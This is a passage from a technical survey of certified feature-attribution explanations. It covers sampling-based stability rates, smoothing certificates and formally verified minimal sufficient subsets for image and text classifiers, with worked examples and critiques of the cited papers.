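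For 250 inputs, they also searched for additions or removals that would change the smoothed prediction, using an attack that needs access only to the model's outputs. The search often found none within radii as large as half the input, or 32 of 64 patches, whereas the certificate can cover at most 4 patches at λ = 1/8. The true radius lies between the two, because a better attack might succeed with fewer changes than the search tried. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the certificates are very conservative, as Xue and colleagues conclude.

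Much of this comes from the proof, which allows f's scores to jump from 0 to 1 whenever an added feature survives. A real classifier's scores seldom change that much when one patch is added, and the changes partly cancel in the average. Jin and colleagues also point out that the Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of masks, although the user cares only about masks near one explanation.

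Xue and colleagues also asked which attribution method suits the certificates best. Starting from an empty subset, they added features in order of score until the subset was consistent and both its radii were at least 1. On 250 inputs per model, SHAP tended to need the fewest features and gradient saliency the most. The differences were often small, and the researchers do not consider the result decisive. The procedure is only a heuristic for finding short explanations, since it never checks whether earlier features can be dropped.

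Accuracy fell as λ fell, most sharply for ResNet50. Vision Transformer and RoBERTa lost less, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the random masking used in training such models. The 2023 paper describes the loss of accuracy as small. Two years later, Jin and colleagues, who include Xue and Wong, call the trade-off severe, and Xue's dissertation calls it the method's most significant limitation. The later assessment seems more accurate, because the models that keep most of their accuracy are lightly smoothed, and for those the method can certify stability to at most one added feature. All of this also assumes that predictions on heavily masked inputs are meaningful, which other researchers dispute.

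## Estimating stability by sampling added features

A single addition that changes the prediction, even among trillions that don't, rules out a certificate of hard stability, which is partly why such certificates cover so few features. Jin and colleagues relax this requirement. They try random additions on the original model to estimate what share of all possible additions leaves the prediction unchanged.

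### The stability rate

The stability rate of a selected subset at radius r is defined over all masks that keep every selected feature and add at most r others. It is the share of these masks on which the model predicts the same class as on the selected subset alone. A rate of 1 means hard stability.

In the alarm example, radius 1 allows three masks for {a, b}: one adds nothing, one adds c and one adds d. Only adding c silences the alarm, so the stability rate is 2/3. Radius 2 also allows the mask that adds both c and d. The alarm sounds with this mask, so the rate rises to 3/4. The rate can rise because it is an average, and the masks added by a larger radius may preserve the prediction more often than the earlier ones. A subset cannot gain hard stability this way, because any subset that is hard-stable at radius 2 is also hard-stable at radius 1.

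Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this, which is to compute a separate rate for additions of exactly one feature, exactly two features and so on, and report the lowest. For {a, b} the separate rates are 1/2 and 1, so the lowest is 1/2 at either radius. This version cannot rise as the radius grows. It also leaves out the mask that adds nothing, which always counts as a success and so inflates the rate in small examples like this one.

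The stability rate does not require the subset to be consistent. For example, the alarm is silent when only the veto c is visible, and it stays silent when one or two other features are added, so {c} has a perfect rate at radii 1 and 2. The alarm sounds on the full input, so {c} gives the wrong prediction, yet its rate is higher than that of {a, b}. Anyone who uses the rate to judge an explanation has to check consistency separately.

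The rate also doesn't depend on how decisive a change is. In an early draft of the paper, Jin and colleagues show a photograph of a cardoon, a thistle-like plant, for which the model switches to "artichoke" when three patches are added to those selected by SHAP. "Artichoke" then leads by only 50.2 per cent to 49.7, but the switch counts as much against the explanation as a confident one would.

### The algorithm and its sample size

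The Stability Certification Algorithm estimates the rate in three steps:

1. Draw N masks at random, with replacement, each mask within the radius being equally likely.
2. Run the model on each masked input.
3. Report the share of the N predictions that match the prediction on the selected subset.

To make all masks equally likely, the first step has to choose the number of added features with probability proportional to how many masks add that number. The second step picks that many unselected features uniformly at random.

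The guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities. Each draw either preserves the prediction or doesn't, and it preserves it with a probability equal to the true rate τ. If τ̂ is the observed share, then

Pr(|τ̂ − τ| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

Here ε is the error the user will tolerate. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of a larger error, and solving for N gives

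N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Jin and colleagues use ε = δ = 0.1, which requires ln(20)/0.02, or about 150, samples. Halving the tolerance ε to 0.05 would raise the number to 600. Increasing the confidence by lowering δ to 0.001 would raise it only to 381.

The formula does not include the number of features or the size of the model. Similarly, the sample an opinion poll needs for a given accuracy hardly depends on the size of the country. The inequality requires only independent draws with a yes-or-no outcome, so it can also apply to steps in a chain of thought.

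With 150 samples, an error of more than 0.1 is most likely when the true rate is one half. Even then, its probability is between 1 and 2 per cent, well below the guaranteed maximum of 10 per cent. Using a bound that holds for every possible rate therefore means taking some unnecessary samples.

In an example on DebugML, LIME and SHAP select similar-looking patches of a photograph. At radius 2, the estimated stability rate is 0.37 for LIME's selection and 0.76 for SHAP's, a difference that a person comparing the two heat maps would probably not have guessed. A tolerance of 0.1 on either side of each estimate still leaves a clear gap, so the difference is very unlikely to come from sampling.

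The certificate is less informative when the rate is close to 1. In the draft's worked example, 96.7 per cent of 150 samples preserve the prediction "cardoon" when up to four patches are added. With a tolerance of 0.1, the true rate could be as low as 86.7 per cent, so more than one in eight additions could change the prediction.

### Rare harmful additions

Jin and colleagues prove a second theorem, that sampling can certify hard stability with high probability, and they apply it with the same 150 samples. But hard stability allows no exceptions, and random sampling can miss a rare one no matter how many samples they take.

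Suppose the image has 196 patches, the explanation selects 49, and adding exactly one of the other 147 changes the prediction. The explanation then fails hard stability at radius 1, the smallest possible radius. There are 148 masks at that radius, counting the one that adds nothing, so each draw misses the harmful mask with probability 147/148. All 150 draws miss it with probability (147/148)^150, or about 36 per cent, and in those runs the explanation would pass with no changed predictions.

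If all 150 sampled predictions are unchanged, the stability rate is at least about 98.5 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. An explanation with one harmful patch satisfies this, since its rate is 99.3 per cent. Calling such a certificate "hard" is therefore misleading, as it guarantees only that harmful additions are rare, while certificates from smoothing guarantee that there are none.

At radius 1, sampling is also unnecessary. Running the model on all 148 masks takes two fewer runs than the 150 samples and shows with certainty whether the attribution is stable. Radius 2 has 10,879 masks, which may be practical to check for a single important prediction. Exhaustive checking is also practical at these radii for the coarser division that Xue and colleagues use, with 64 patches, 16 of them selected. It takes 49 runs at radius 1 and 1,177 at radius 2, and the certificate applies to the original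 model. Their smoothed model needs 64 runs per prediction and, at λ = 1/4, can certify at most two added patches. Exhaustive checking takes a lot of compute only at radii of 3 and above. It needs 213,053 runs at radius 4, the largest radius that smoothing can certify at λ = 1/8.

### Which additions the samples contain

The definition covers adding "up to" r features, but the number of masks grows so quickly with the number of added features that small additions barely affect the average. With 147 unselected patches, radius 5 allows about 553 million masks, and 96.5 per cent of them add exactly five patches. Only about one in 3.8 million adds a single patch. The stability rate at radius 5 is therefore in effect the rate for adding five patches, and it can't be used to judge the effect of adding just one.

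How much this matters depends on how patches interact. If a patch changes the prediction whatever else is visible, 150 draws at radius 5 will almost certainly include it, because about 3.4 per cent of the masks contain it. A larger radius makes such a patch easier to find. But other patches may cancel a patch's effect, as d cancels the effect of c in the alarm rule. If a patch changes the prediction only when it is added alone, the rate at radius 5 will be practically 1, even though adding that one patch changes the prediction. Users who care about small additions should estimate the rate at each small radius separately, or check those additions exhaustively.

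At large radii, by contrast, most masks add fewer patches than the radius allows. There are more ways to choose 73 or 74 patches out of 147 than any other number, so once the radius is well above that, nearly all masks add about half of the unselected patches. At radius 100, about 95 per cent of uniformly drawn masks add between 62 and 85 patches, and only about one in 250,000 adds exactly 100. The rates at radius 100 and radius 147 are therefore almost the same for any explanation, and a flat curve at the right-hand end of such a graph is not evidence that the explanation withstands ever larger additions. Jin and colleagues point out that 100 patches is far beyond what smoothing can certify, which is also true of the 74 or so that most masks add.

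A uniform distribution may also poorly describe the additions people would make. Five random patches from a photograph are often all background. A person checking whether an explanation had left something out would reveal a whole object, or the region that looked most suspicious. In DebugML's example of an unstable explanation, LIME's patches from a photograph are enough for the model to predict "sea turtle", but adding three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef". If the picture contains a reef, a person would naturally try the three patches that show it best, but random draws will seldom select all three. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, describing their certificates as statistical rather than adversarial and saying that this may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

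### Comparing attribution methods

For their main experiments, Jin and colleagues used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class, and 10,653 tweets from six parts of TweetEval, a set of tweet classification tasks that include detecting irony, hate speech and emotion. They tested Vision Transformer and two sizes of ResNet on the photographs and RoBERTa on the tweets. For each input, they selected the top quarter of the features according to each of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and MFABA, a newer gradient-based method. They also included a random ranking for comparison.

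On photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the two gradient-based methods, and all four did better than random selection. A random quarter of the patches often misses the object, so any reasonable method should beat it. LIME and SHAP may have done better than the gradient-based methods partly because, like the stability test, they use the model's outputs on masked images, whereas gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to an unmasked image.

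For RoBERTa the methods were hard to tell apart, perhaps partly because tweets are short. Tweets in the emotion task average 28 tokens, according to the early draft, so a typical explanation selects 7 tokens and leaves 21 to add. When a tweet had too few tokens for a given radius, Jin and colleagues repeated its last available rate, so the curves contain little new information at large radii. But short texts can't explain why the methods were also hard to tell apart at small radii. The choice of attribution method may simply matter less for these classifiers.

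In the draft's experiment on 50 images with randomly chosen subsets, stability rates also tended to be higher when the selected subset was larger. A comparison between methods is therefore fair only if they select the same number of features, as they do here. A user can also raise the rate by selecting more features, but this makes the explanation less concise. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the ranking cutoff and the masking method, and that they tried only square patches and the top quarter of the ranking.

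### Comparison with smoothing certificates

DebugML describes the new guarantees as "orders of magnitude greater" than those of existing methods. The graph behind this claim plots two different quantities on the same axis. For sampling, it shows the average share of additions that preserve the prediction, and for smoothing, the share of inputs whose certified radius is at least r. If every photograph had one patch among its 147 unselected ones that changed the prediction when added, the sampling figure at radius 1 would be 99.3 per cent, while the smoothing figure would be zero even with a perfect certification method.

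The smoothing curve drops to zero beyond a radius of 1/(2λ), the largest the proof can certify, although the smoothed models may well be stable further out. The sampling curve continues past that radius because sampling gives a weaker guarantee. Sampling is more useful for ranking explanations, since the smoothing certificates barely distinguished between attribution methods in these experiments. The certificates still give the stronger guarantee, for anyone who can accept the smoothed model and a radius of one or two features. On tweets they were competitive at small radii, but only with λ = 1/8, which drops seven out of eight tokens on average.

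### The monotone basis

Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ between 1/2 and 1, can raise the stability rate even though it is too mild for a certificate of hard stability. They offer a mathematical explanation based on how a model's score depends on combinations of features.

The analysis begins with the Fourier expansion, the usual tool for functions of zeros and ones. In this expansion, smoothing spreads the weight of each set of features over all of its subsets. The smoothed score provably varies less across random masks, but this result is about masks in general, while the stability rate involves only additions to one particular subset. The Fourier expansion also treats adding and removing a feature symmetrically. Even the function "a AND b" has four terms, each with a weight of 1/4 or −1/4.

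The monotone basis is simpler for this purpose. In this basis, the score is a sum of terms, one for each set T of features, and each term counts only if every feature in T is visible. For example, "a AND b" is the single term ab. The alarm rule's polynomial, ab − abc + abcd, is already in this form. For any model, the weight of T is the score when only the features in T are visible, minus the weights of all smaller sets inside T. As in the alarm example, smoothing multiplies this weight by λ^|T|, where |T| is the number of features in T. With λ = 0.8, a term with one feature keeps 80 per cent of its weight and a term with ten features keeps 11 per cent.

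To bound the stability rate, the proof first replaces the classifier with a single score and counts an addition as preserving the prediction if the score moves by at most a margin γ. By Markov's inequality, the share of additions that move the score by more than γ is at most the average movement divided by γ. The average movement is at most Q, the sum of the absolute weights of the terms that new features can switch on, each multiplied by the probability that a random addition switches it on. The stability rate is therefore at least 1 − Q/γ. Smoothing multiplies every weight in Q by λ or less, so the smoothed model's rate is at least 1 − λQ/γ. For example, if Q/γ is 0.5, smoothing with λ = 0.8 raises the guaranteed rate from 50 to 60 per cent.

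### A missing group of terms

The third step contains a mistake. In both the preprint and the earlier draft, Jin and colleagues count only terms made up entirely of new features, but an added feature can also complete a term whose other features were already selected.

In the alarm rule, adding c to {a, b} completes the term abc, which has weight −1, so the score falls from 1 to 0. The printed formula counts only terms made up of c alone, and there are none, so it gives a change of zero. At radius 2 it also omits abcd. Q is therefore zero at both radii, and the formula guarantees a stability rate of 1, though the true rates are 2/3 at radius 1 and 3/4 at radius 2. A companion formula for hard stability has the same flaw and would certify {a, b} at every radius.

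The fix is to count every term that contains at least one new feature and is complete after the addition. For {a, b} at radius 1, the only such term is abc, and one mask in three completes it, so Q is 1/3. The margin is 1/2, which gives a guaranteed rate of 1/3, a valid bound but well below the actual rate of 2/3. At radius 2, half of the masks complete abc and a quarter complete abcd, so Q is 3/4, which exceeds the margin, and the bound gives no guarantee.

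The conclusion about smoothing still holds after the correction. Every term in the corrected sum has at least one feature, so smoothing multiplies its weight by λ or less, and terms that mix selected and new features often shrink much more. However, the claim that Q depends only on terms with at most r features is false. With 49 selected patches and a radius of 5, a term with as many as 54 patches can contribute. Q is therefore larger than the printed formula implies, and for a real image classifier it may well exceed the margin, in which case neither the original nor the smoothed bound guarantees anything.

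### The margin can shrink too

The theorem keeps γ the same before and after smoothing. But γ is meant to be the distance from the score to the decision boundary, and smoothing moves the score. With λ = 3/4 and features dropped independently, the alarm rule gives:

| Features visible | Original prediction | Smoothed score for "alarm" | Smoothed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
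| a, b, c | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| a, b, d | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 0.46 | 0 |

The smoothed rule still predicts "alarm" from {a, b}, but two of the four masks now give "no alarm", where only one did before. Mild smoothing has therefore lowered the stability rate at radius 2 from 3/4 to 1/2. With γ fixed at 1/2, the theorem's definition would count all four masks as preserving the prediction, because no score moves by more than 0.42. But the actual margin at {a, b} has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.06.

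Once repaired, the theorem is about how far scores move. Drawing conclusions about predictions also requires knowing the smoothed model's margin, and the bound improves only if smoothing shrinks Q by a larger factor than it shrinks the margin. This condition plausibly holds for an image classifier that recognises the object almost as well with a tenth of the patches missing. It fails for the alarm, which needs both features in {a, b}. According to the draft, the theorem also compares only bounds, so the real effect of smoothing could be better or worse than the comparison suggests.

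### Mild smoothing in experiments

The evidence for mild smoothing is therefore mainly experimental. Jin and colleagues measured stability rates on 200 photographs and on 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens, using a random quarter of the features as the selected subset and averaging the model's output over 32 random masks. Smoothing generally raised the rate. The gain was largest for the two ResNets, smaller for RoBERTa and smallest for Vision Transformer, and it was greater at small radii. In the draft's smaller experiments, heavier smoothing did not always increase the gain. Because the subsets were random, these results describe how the models respond to masking, and it is not yet known whether stability would improve as much for features selected by LIME or SHAP.

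The published paper describes the accuracy of mildly smoothed models as preserved, which is generous at the lower end of the range. The draft gives figures for 1,000 photographs and for the emotion task, with models that had no extra training on masked inputs:

| Share of features kept (λ) | Vision Transformer | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 1/2 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 1/4 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

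At λ = 1/2, the boundary between mild and heavy smoothing, Vision Transformer loses about 8 percentage points of accuracy and RoBERTa about 11. Values closer to 1 reduce accuracy less, and the sampling algorithm can certify those models as easily as the original. But the algorithm doesn't need smoothing, so the only reason to smooth is to make the predictions themselves more stable, and lower accuracy is a large sacrifice for that gain.

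## Provably minimal sufficient subsets

Stability certificates cover only changes in which a hidden feature goes from its baseline value to its actual value. But an image patch that doesn't affect the prediction when it is black or when it shows its real content may still change the prediction when it is grey. A sufficient subset rules this out because it fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. Researchers in formal verification can also prove that such a subset contains no unnecessary features.

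### Sufficient, subset-minimal and minimum

Let S be a set of features and D a domain, meaning the collection of inputs one is prepared to consider. S is sufficient for the prediction f(x) over D if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in D that agrees with x on S.

Whether a subset S is sufficient depends on the domain, meaning the values that the features outside S may take. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, let these features take any possible value, while Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, let them move by at most a small amount ε from their actual values.

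The whole input is always sufficient, so the goal is to find small sufficient subsets. A sufficient subset is subset-minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. It is minimum if no sufficient subset has fewer features. Bassan and Katz illustrate the difference with a tiny network whose three inputs are all 1. The first two inputs together determine the prediction, but neither does alone, so they form a subset-minimal explanation. The third input alone also determines the prediction, so it is the minimum explanation.

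Minimal sufficient subsets come from the notion of a prime implicant in logic, which is a set of conditions that together make a formula true and none of which can be dropped. Shih, Choi and Darwiche applied this notion to Bayesian network classifiers in 2018. A year later, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed such subsets for neural networks. They called them "abductive explanations" because abduction is reasoning from an observation back to premises that would entail it. According to Wu and colleagues, these networks had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguished between only two handwritten digits.

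### One pass of deletion

Nearly all the tools use the same algorithm, which Wu and colleagues trace to a 1991 method for locating contradictory constraints in linear programs. It starts with every feature in the subset and tests them one at a time. To test a feature, it lets that feature and those already dropped vary, then runs a verifier, a program that either finds an input in the domain that changes the prediction or proves that none exists. The algorithm keeps the feature if the verifier finds such an input and otherwise drops it permanently.

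For the alarm rule, with all features on and a domain of all zeros and ones, this takes four queries:

| Feature tested | Features free | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a = 0 | keep a |
| b | b | b = 0 | keep b |
| c | c | none | drop c |
| d | c, d | c = 1, d = 0 | keep d |

The result is {a, b, d}. The algorithm doesn't need to retest a and b after removing c, because every superset of a sufficient subset is sufficient: fixing more features leaves fewer inputs that could change the prediction. Suppose the algorithm kept feature i when its current subset was T. Then T without i was not sufficient. The final subset S lies inside T, so S without i lies inside T without i. If S without i were sufficient, T without i would be too, which contradicts the counterexample. So no kept feature can become superfluous later. For the same reason, dropping several features from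 S at once can't leave a sufficient subset.

The proof of minimality requires a verifier that always reaches an answer. In practice verifiers run out of time, and the algorithm then keeps the feature being tested. Wu and colleagues point out that the resulting subset is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

### How sufficiency relates to stability

Masking gives each unselected feature either its actual value or its baseline value. A subset is therefore fully stable exactly when it is sufficient over the domain that contains only those two values for each feature. A subset that is sufficient over a larger domain containing these inputs, such as the whole input space, is also consistent and hard-stable at every radius. This guarantee applies to the original model, and no smoothing certificate extends to every radius.

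The converse fails once a feature can take a third value. Suppose an alarm sounds when a is on and a temperature reading is outside the range from 40 to 60 degrees. The reading is 80 and its baseline value is 0. The subset {a} is fully stable because the alarm sounds whether the reading is shown or replaced by the baseline, but it is not sufficient because a reading of 50 would silence the alarm.

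Stability at a fixed radius is weaker still, and supersets do not always inherit it. Suppose the original rule is changed so that silencing the alarm requires both c and e, and d still cancels their effect. The subset {a, b} then has a radius of 1, because no single addition silences the alarm, but its superset {a, b, c} has a radius of 0, because adding e silences it.

This invalidates the proof that one pass is enough. Suppose the deletion algorithm runs on the five features, requires consistency and stability at radius 1, and tests d first. Without d the alarm is silent, so d stays. The algorithm then drops c and e, keeps a and b, and returns {a, b, d}. But {a, b} already meets both requirements, so d is unnecessary.

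A second pass would remove d here, but in general, repeated passes only show that no single feature can be removed. For plain consistency, the prediction may change when exactly one of two features is missing and return when both are, so the two could be removed together even though neither can be removed alone. Proving minimality at a fixed radius therefore requires a much wider search, whereas full stability, as a form of sufficiency, needs only the single pass.

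### Querying a neural network

The alarm rule has so few inputs that one can find counterexamples by hand. For a neural network, Ignatiev and colleagues translate the question into constraints. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Linear inequalities describe each neuron, with a yes-or-no variable recording whether its input is positive. A solver then searches for an input that keeps the subset's features at their actual values but gives another class a score at least as high as the predicted class's. The number of combinations of cases doubles with every neuron, so the queries become slow.

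*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of these searches with interval arithmetic. In the paper's example, a network has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Its two hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with negative results set to zero. Its two outputs are the sum and difference of the hidden values. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class.

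With x₁ fixed at 0.7 and x₂ free, the first hidden value lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. The first output is therefore at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0, which proves that x₂ is unnecessary without calling the solver. With x₁ also free, the two output ranges overlap. This does not prove that x₁ is necessary, because the intervals can be wider than the range of values the network actually produces. The solver would find that the outputs tie at x₁ = 0, so x₁ stays and is the whole explanation.

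When the intervals are inconclusive, Gomes and colleagues still use them to simplify the solver's constraints. For example, a neuron whose input is certainly positive no longer needs its yes-or-no variable. Both versions return the same subsets, but on a network with six layers of twelve neurons, the total time for 180 small images of digits fell from 3,505 seconds to 376. For 20 larger images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network with six layers of eight neurons, it fell from 9,171 seconds to 2,513, or about two minutes per image. The method became slower on some of the smaller networks. The solver accounts for only 0.13 of those 2,513 seconds, so almost all the time now goes to computing bounds and rewriting constraints, although Gomes and colleagues describe the overhead of the extra steps as minimal.

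### Sizes and run times

Wu and colleagues used the exact verifier Marabou on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. With ε at 5 per cent of the brightness range, the average subset contained 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to find. For a small convolutional network that classifies German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, they set ε to 0.5 per cent, and the average subset contained 357 of the 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes.

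The order in which pixels are tested strongly affects the size of the subset. Wu and colleagues first test the pixels whose replacement lowers the predicted class's score the least, because these are the most likely to be removed. When they tested pixels in random order instead, the MNIST subsets grew to 294 pixels on average. Each subset was still minimal, so a provably minimal subset can be much larger than the smallest sufficient one.

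They also tried networks with about 51,000 and 106,000 ReLU neurons, where exact verification is too slow. For these they used a faster verifier that sometimes fails to find an existing proof. It took about half an hour per image on the smaller network and two and a half hours on the larger. The resulting subsets are sufficient, but nobody knows how many of their pixels are superfluous. On the small MNIST network, replacing the exact verifier with the faster one raised the average subset size from 181 pixels to 331.

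Bassan and Katz bound how far a subset can be from the minimum size. If changing one feature alone can alter the prediction, every sufficient subset must contain that feature, because features outside the subset are free to change. If changing two features together can alter the prediction, every sufficient subset must contain at least one of them. The number of single features, plus the fewest features needed to cover all the remaining pairs, is a lower bound on the size of the minimum. In the alarm example, switching off a, b or d alone silences the alarm, so the bound is 3 and {a, b, d} is the minimum.

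Bassan and Katz tested this on MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, using networks with two hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons and letting pixels take any value. The test was hard because they picked the 100 images each network was least confident about. After an hour, the subsets were on average at most 1.61 times as large as the minimum for digits and 1.19 times for clothing. Most of the digit runs hit the time limit, so their subsets were often not proved minimal. When Bassan and Katz grouped neighbouring pixels into regions and freed whole regions at a time, every run finished within the hour, but the resulting subsets contained many more pixels.

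Another way to save time is to shrink the network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave alike and keep track of the error this introduces. The smaller network returns a range for each class score that is guaranteed to contain the original score. If the range for the predicted class stays above all the others, the subset is sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the method runs the counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature stays in the subset; otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The result is the same subset that ordinary deletion finds, but the average time fell from 208 seconds to 122 for digits and from six and a half hours to under three for traffic signs.

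Bassan and colleagues also checked two popular methods that search for nearly sufficient subsets by sampling: Anchors, a successor to LIME, and SIS. The subsets Anchors found were sufficient for 25 per cent of digits, 17 per cent of traffic signs and 3 per cent of photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. SIS did worse on all three. Anchors aims only for nearly sufficient subsets and takes about a second, so it did not fail at its intended task, but these figures show that subsets that pass sampling are seldom provably sufficient.

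### Freeing many features at once

Deletion is slow partly because it tests features one after another. Testing each feature separately and then freeing every one that passed would be faster but unsound. For example, suppose the rule is (a AND b) OR (c AND d) and all four features are on. Freeing only a cannot change the prediction, because c and d still hold, and freeing only c cannot change it, because a and b still hold. But freeing both a and c can change the prediction, because both can then be off.

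One remedy is to test features in batches. According to *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), the VeriX+ tool from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) splits the remaining features in half and looks for consecutive runs that can be removed together, which gives the same result as sequential deletion with fewer queries. FAME's own method needs no fixed order. It computes a linear upper bound on how much each other class could gain on the predicted one, so each feature has a worst-case contribution and these contributions can be added. Suppose the predicted class leads by 1.0 and four features could contribute at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The first three can be removed together because their total of 0.6 is less than the lead, but adding the fourth would raise the total to 1.2.

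FAME picks the cheapest features greedily, recomputes the bound for a domain in which only a limited number of further features may vary, and repeats until it can free nothing more. This leaves a sufficient subset that is minimal only as far as the linear bounds can tell. VeriX+ with Marabou then removes what remains superfluous. Boumazouza and colleagues report these averages, with ε at 5 per cent for digits and 1 per cent for traffic signs:

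| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME claims consistent gains in size and time, but the subsets got larger for the fully connected traffic-sign network. For the same network, a single round of FAME left 243 pixels and the repeated version left 333, which is odd because repetition should only free more pixels.

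Boumazouza and colleagues also produced sufficient subsets for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, which exact verifiers cannot handle. All of these networks are far smaller than the Vision Transformer whose stability rate Jin and colleagues estimate with 150 samples.

Text needs a different definition of the domain because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by a small percentage. La Malfa, Michelmore and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, study classifiers that judge the sentiment of a text. According to Wu and colleagues, the method lets each free word change into any of its k closest words in the model's numerical representation of vocabulary. The guarantee then covers these substitutions but not the deletion of words, so it does not imply stability under masking. La Malfa and colleagues can also assign each word a weight and look for the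 sufficient subset with the lowest total weight instead of the fewest words.

Deletion alone is not enough to find such an optimum. The usual approach collects counterexamples, each of which changes some set of features. A sufficient subset must contain at least one feature from every such set. The method computes the smallest subset that meets this condition for the counterexamples found so far, then uses the verifier to check whether that subset is sufficient. If it isn't, the method adds the new counterexample to the list and repeats. The first subset to pass the check is the minimum, but the list can grow exponentially long. Wu and colleagues think this takes too much computation for large images.

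### When several subsets are minimal

A prediction can have more than one minimal sufficient subset. For the rule (a AND b) OR (c AND d) with all four features true, {a, b} and {c, d} are both subset-minimal and of minimum size, yet they share no features. Deletion returns {c, d} if it tests a and b first, and {a, b} if it tests c and d first. A rule that needs any five of ten features has 252 minimal subsets. Wu and colleagues call the features outside the subset "irrelevant", which is misleading because another order of testing might have put them in the explanation.

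Gomes and colleagues accept this and regard each subset as a valid justification that highlights a different aspect of the input. That seems right for someone who needs a justification, such as a lender who must show that an applicant's income and savings were enough for approval. It is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know everything the model relied on.

Wu and colleagues suggest using size as a rough proxy for trustworthiness, partly because the smaller subsets in their experiments looked more sensible. But looking sensible is a matter of plausibility, and size cannot be used to choose between equally small subsets such as {a, b} and {c, d}. A better feature order does not solve the problem either, because, as Boumazouza and colleagues note, finding one requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation was supposed to reveal. Their method avoids a fixed order, but its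 greedy choices still select one subset among many.

A better reply is to report the features that all the minimal subsets share. By Bassan and Katz's argument, every feature that can alter the prediction on its own belongs to all of them. If a feature cannot alter the prediction on its own, the remaining features are sufficient together, and deletion can shrink them to a minimal subset without it. One query per feature, with everything else fixed, therefore finds exactly the features that every sufficient subset must contain. Bassan and Katz found that these queries were fast, since only one feature varies. For the alarm, the shared features are a, b and d. For (a AND b) OR (c AND d) there are none, and a user who learns this will not mistake {a, b} for the only minimal subset.

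### What a small domain leaves out

The more serious objection is that ε is very small. In an image with 256 brightness levels, an ε of 0.5 per cent is about one level. The traffic-sign certificates from Wu and colleagues therefore guarantee that the prediction stays the same if every pixel outside the subset gets about one level brighter or darker. They do not cover rain, shadow or a sticker on the sign. They also do not cover masking, unless the hidden pixels were already within one level of the baseline value, so sufficiency at this ε does not generally imply stability.

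If the domain is small, the explanation can also be empty. When no change within ε alters the prediction, the empty set is sufficient and is the only minimal subset. Wu and colleagues found that this happens for one image of a zero at ε = 1 per cent. Boumazouza and colleagues leave such images out of their averages. The size of a subset thus depends on both the network's robustness and the choice of ε, so a small subset may just reflect a small ε.

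Wu and colleagues reply that letting features take any value is neither necessary nor realistic, and that users can choose ε to suit their application. They also map the largest ε at which each pixel can be left free to vary, which is more informative than a subset for a single ε. But their motivating example, a model that diagnoses skin disease, needs a large domain. The model appears to rely on the lesions alone, but gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions and different skin tones. They argue that a verified explanation would expose this by including skin tone. If the features are pixels and ε is 0.5 per cent, however, no input in the domain shows a patient with a noticeably different skin tone, so the explanation could be verified without revealing the bias.

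The same gap affects how people read the pictures. Wu (2024), in a blog post also titled *VeriX*, says the subset for a handwritten 2 includes black background pixels because the digit might be a 0 or a 3 if they were white. With ε at 5 per cent, as in the main MNIST comparison, no black pixel can turn white, so the counterexample that keeps such a pixel in the subset is a faint change spread over many pixels. This change resembles an adversarial attack more than a different digit.

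Bassan and Katz avoid these problems by letting free pixels take any value, so their subsets are stable at every radius for any baseline value. However, a feature may stay in the subset because of a counterexample that no camera would produce. The choice is easier for tabular data, because the range of an attribute such as age or income has an obvious meaning, and Gomes and colleagues use the full range. For images, a domain of realistic changes would be more useful than either extreme, but someone would first have to specify it in a form that a verifier can handle.

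## The cost of minimality and its probabilistic relaxations

Deletion can take hours to find a minimal sufficient subset, even for a small image. Better verifiers will shorten this time, but some of the computation may be unavoidable. Researchers have used complexity theory, which studies how fast the work a problem requires grows with its size, to determine which minimal explanations are infeasible to compute in general. Others have relaxed sufficiency to allow rare exceptions, which makes explanations smaller but makes their minimality harder to establish.

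### Checking, shrinking and minimising

Three problems, in increasing order of difficulty, are checking whether a given subset of features is sufficient, finding a subset-minimal sufficient subset, and finding a minimum-size one. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) settled the complexity of the first and third for models with binary features. The second reduces to the first, because deleting features one at a time requires only one sufficiency check per feature.

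| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a subset | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal one | P | P | one coNP check per feature |
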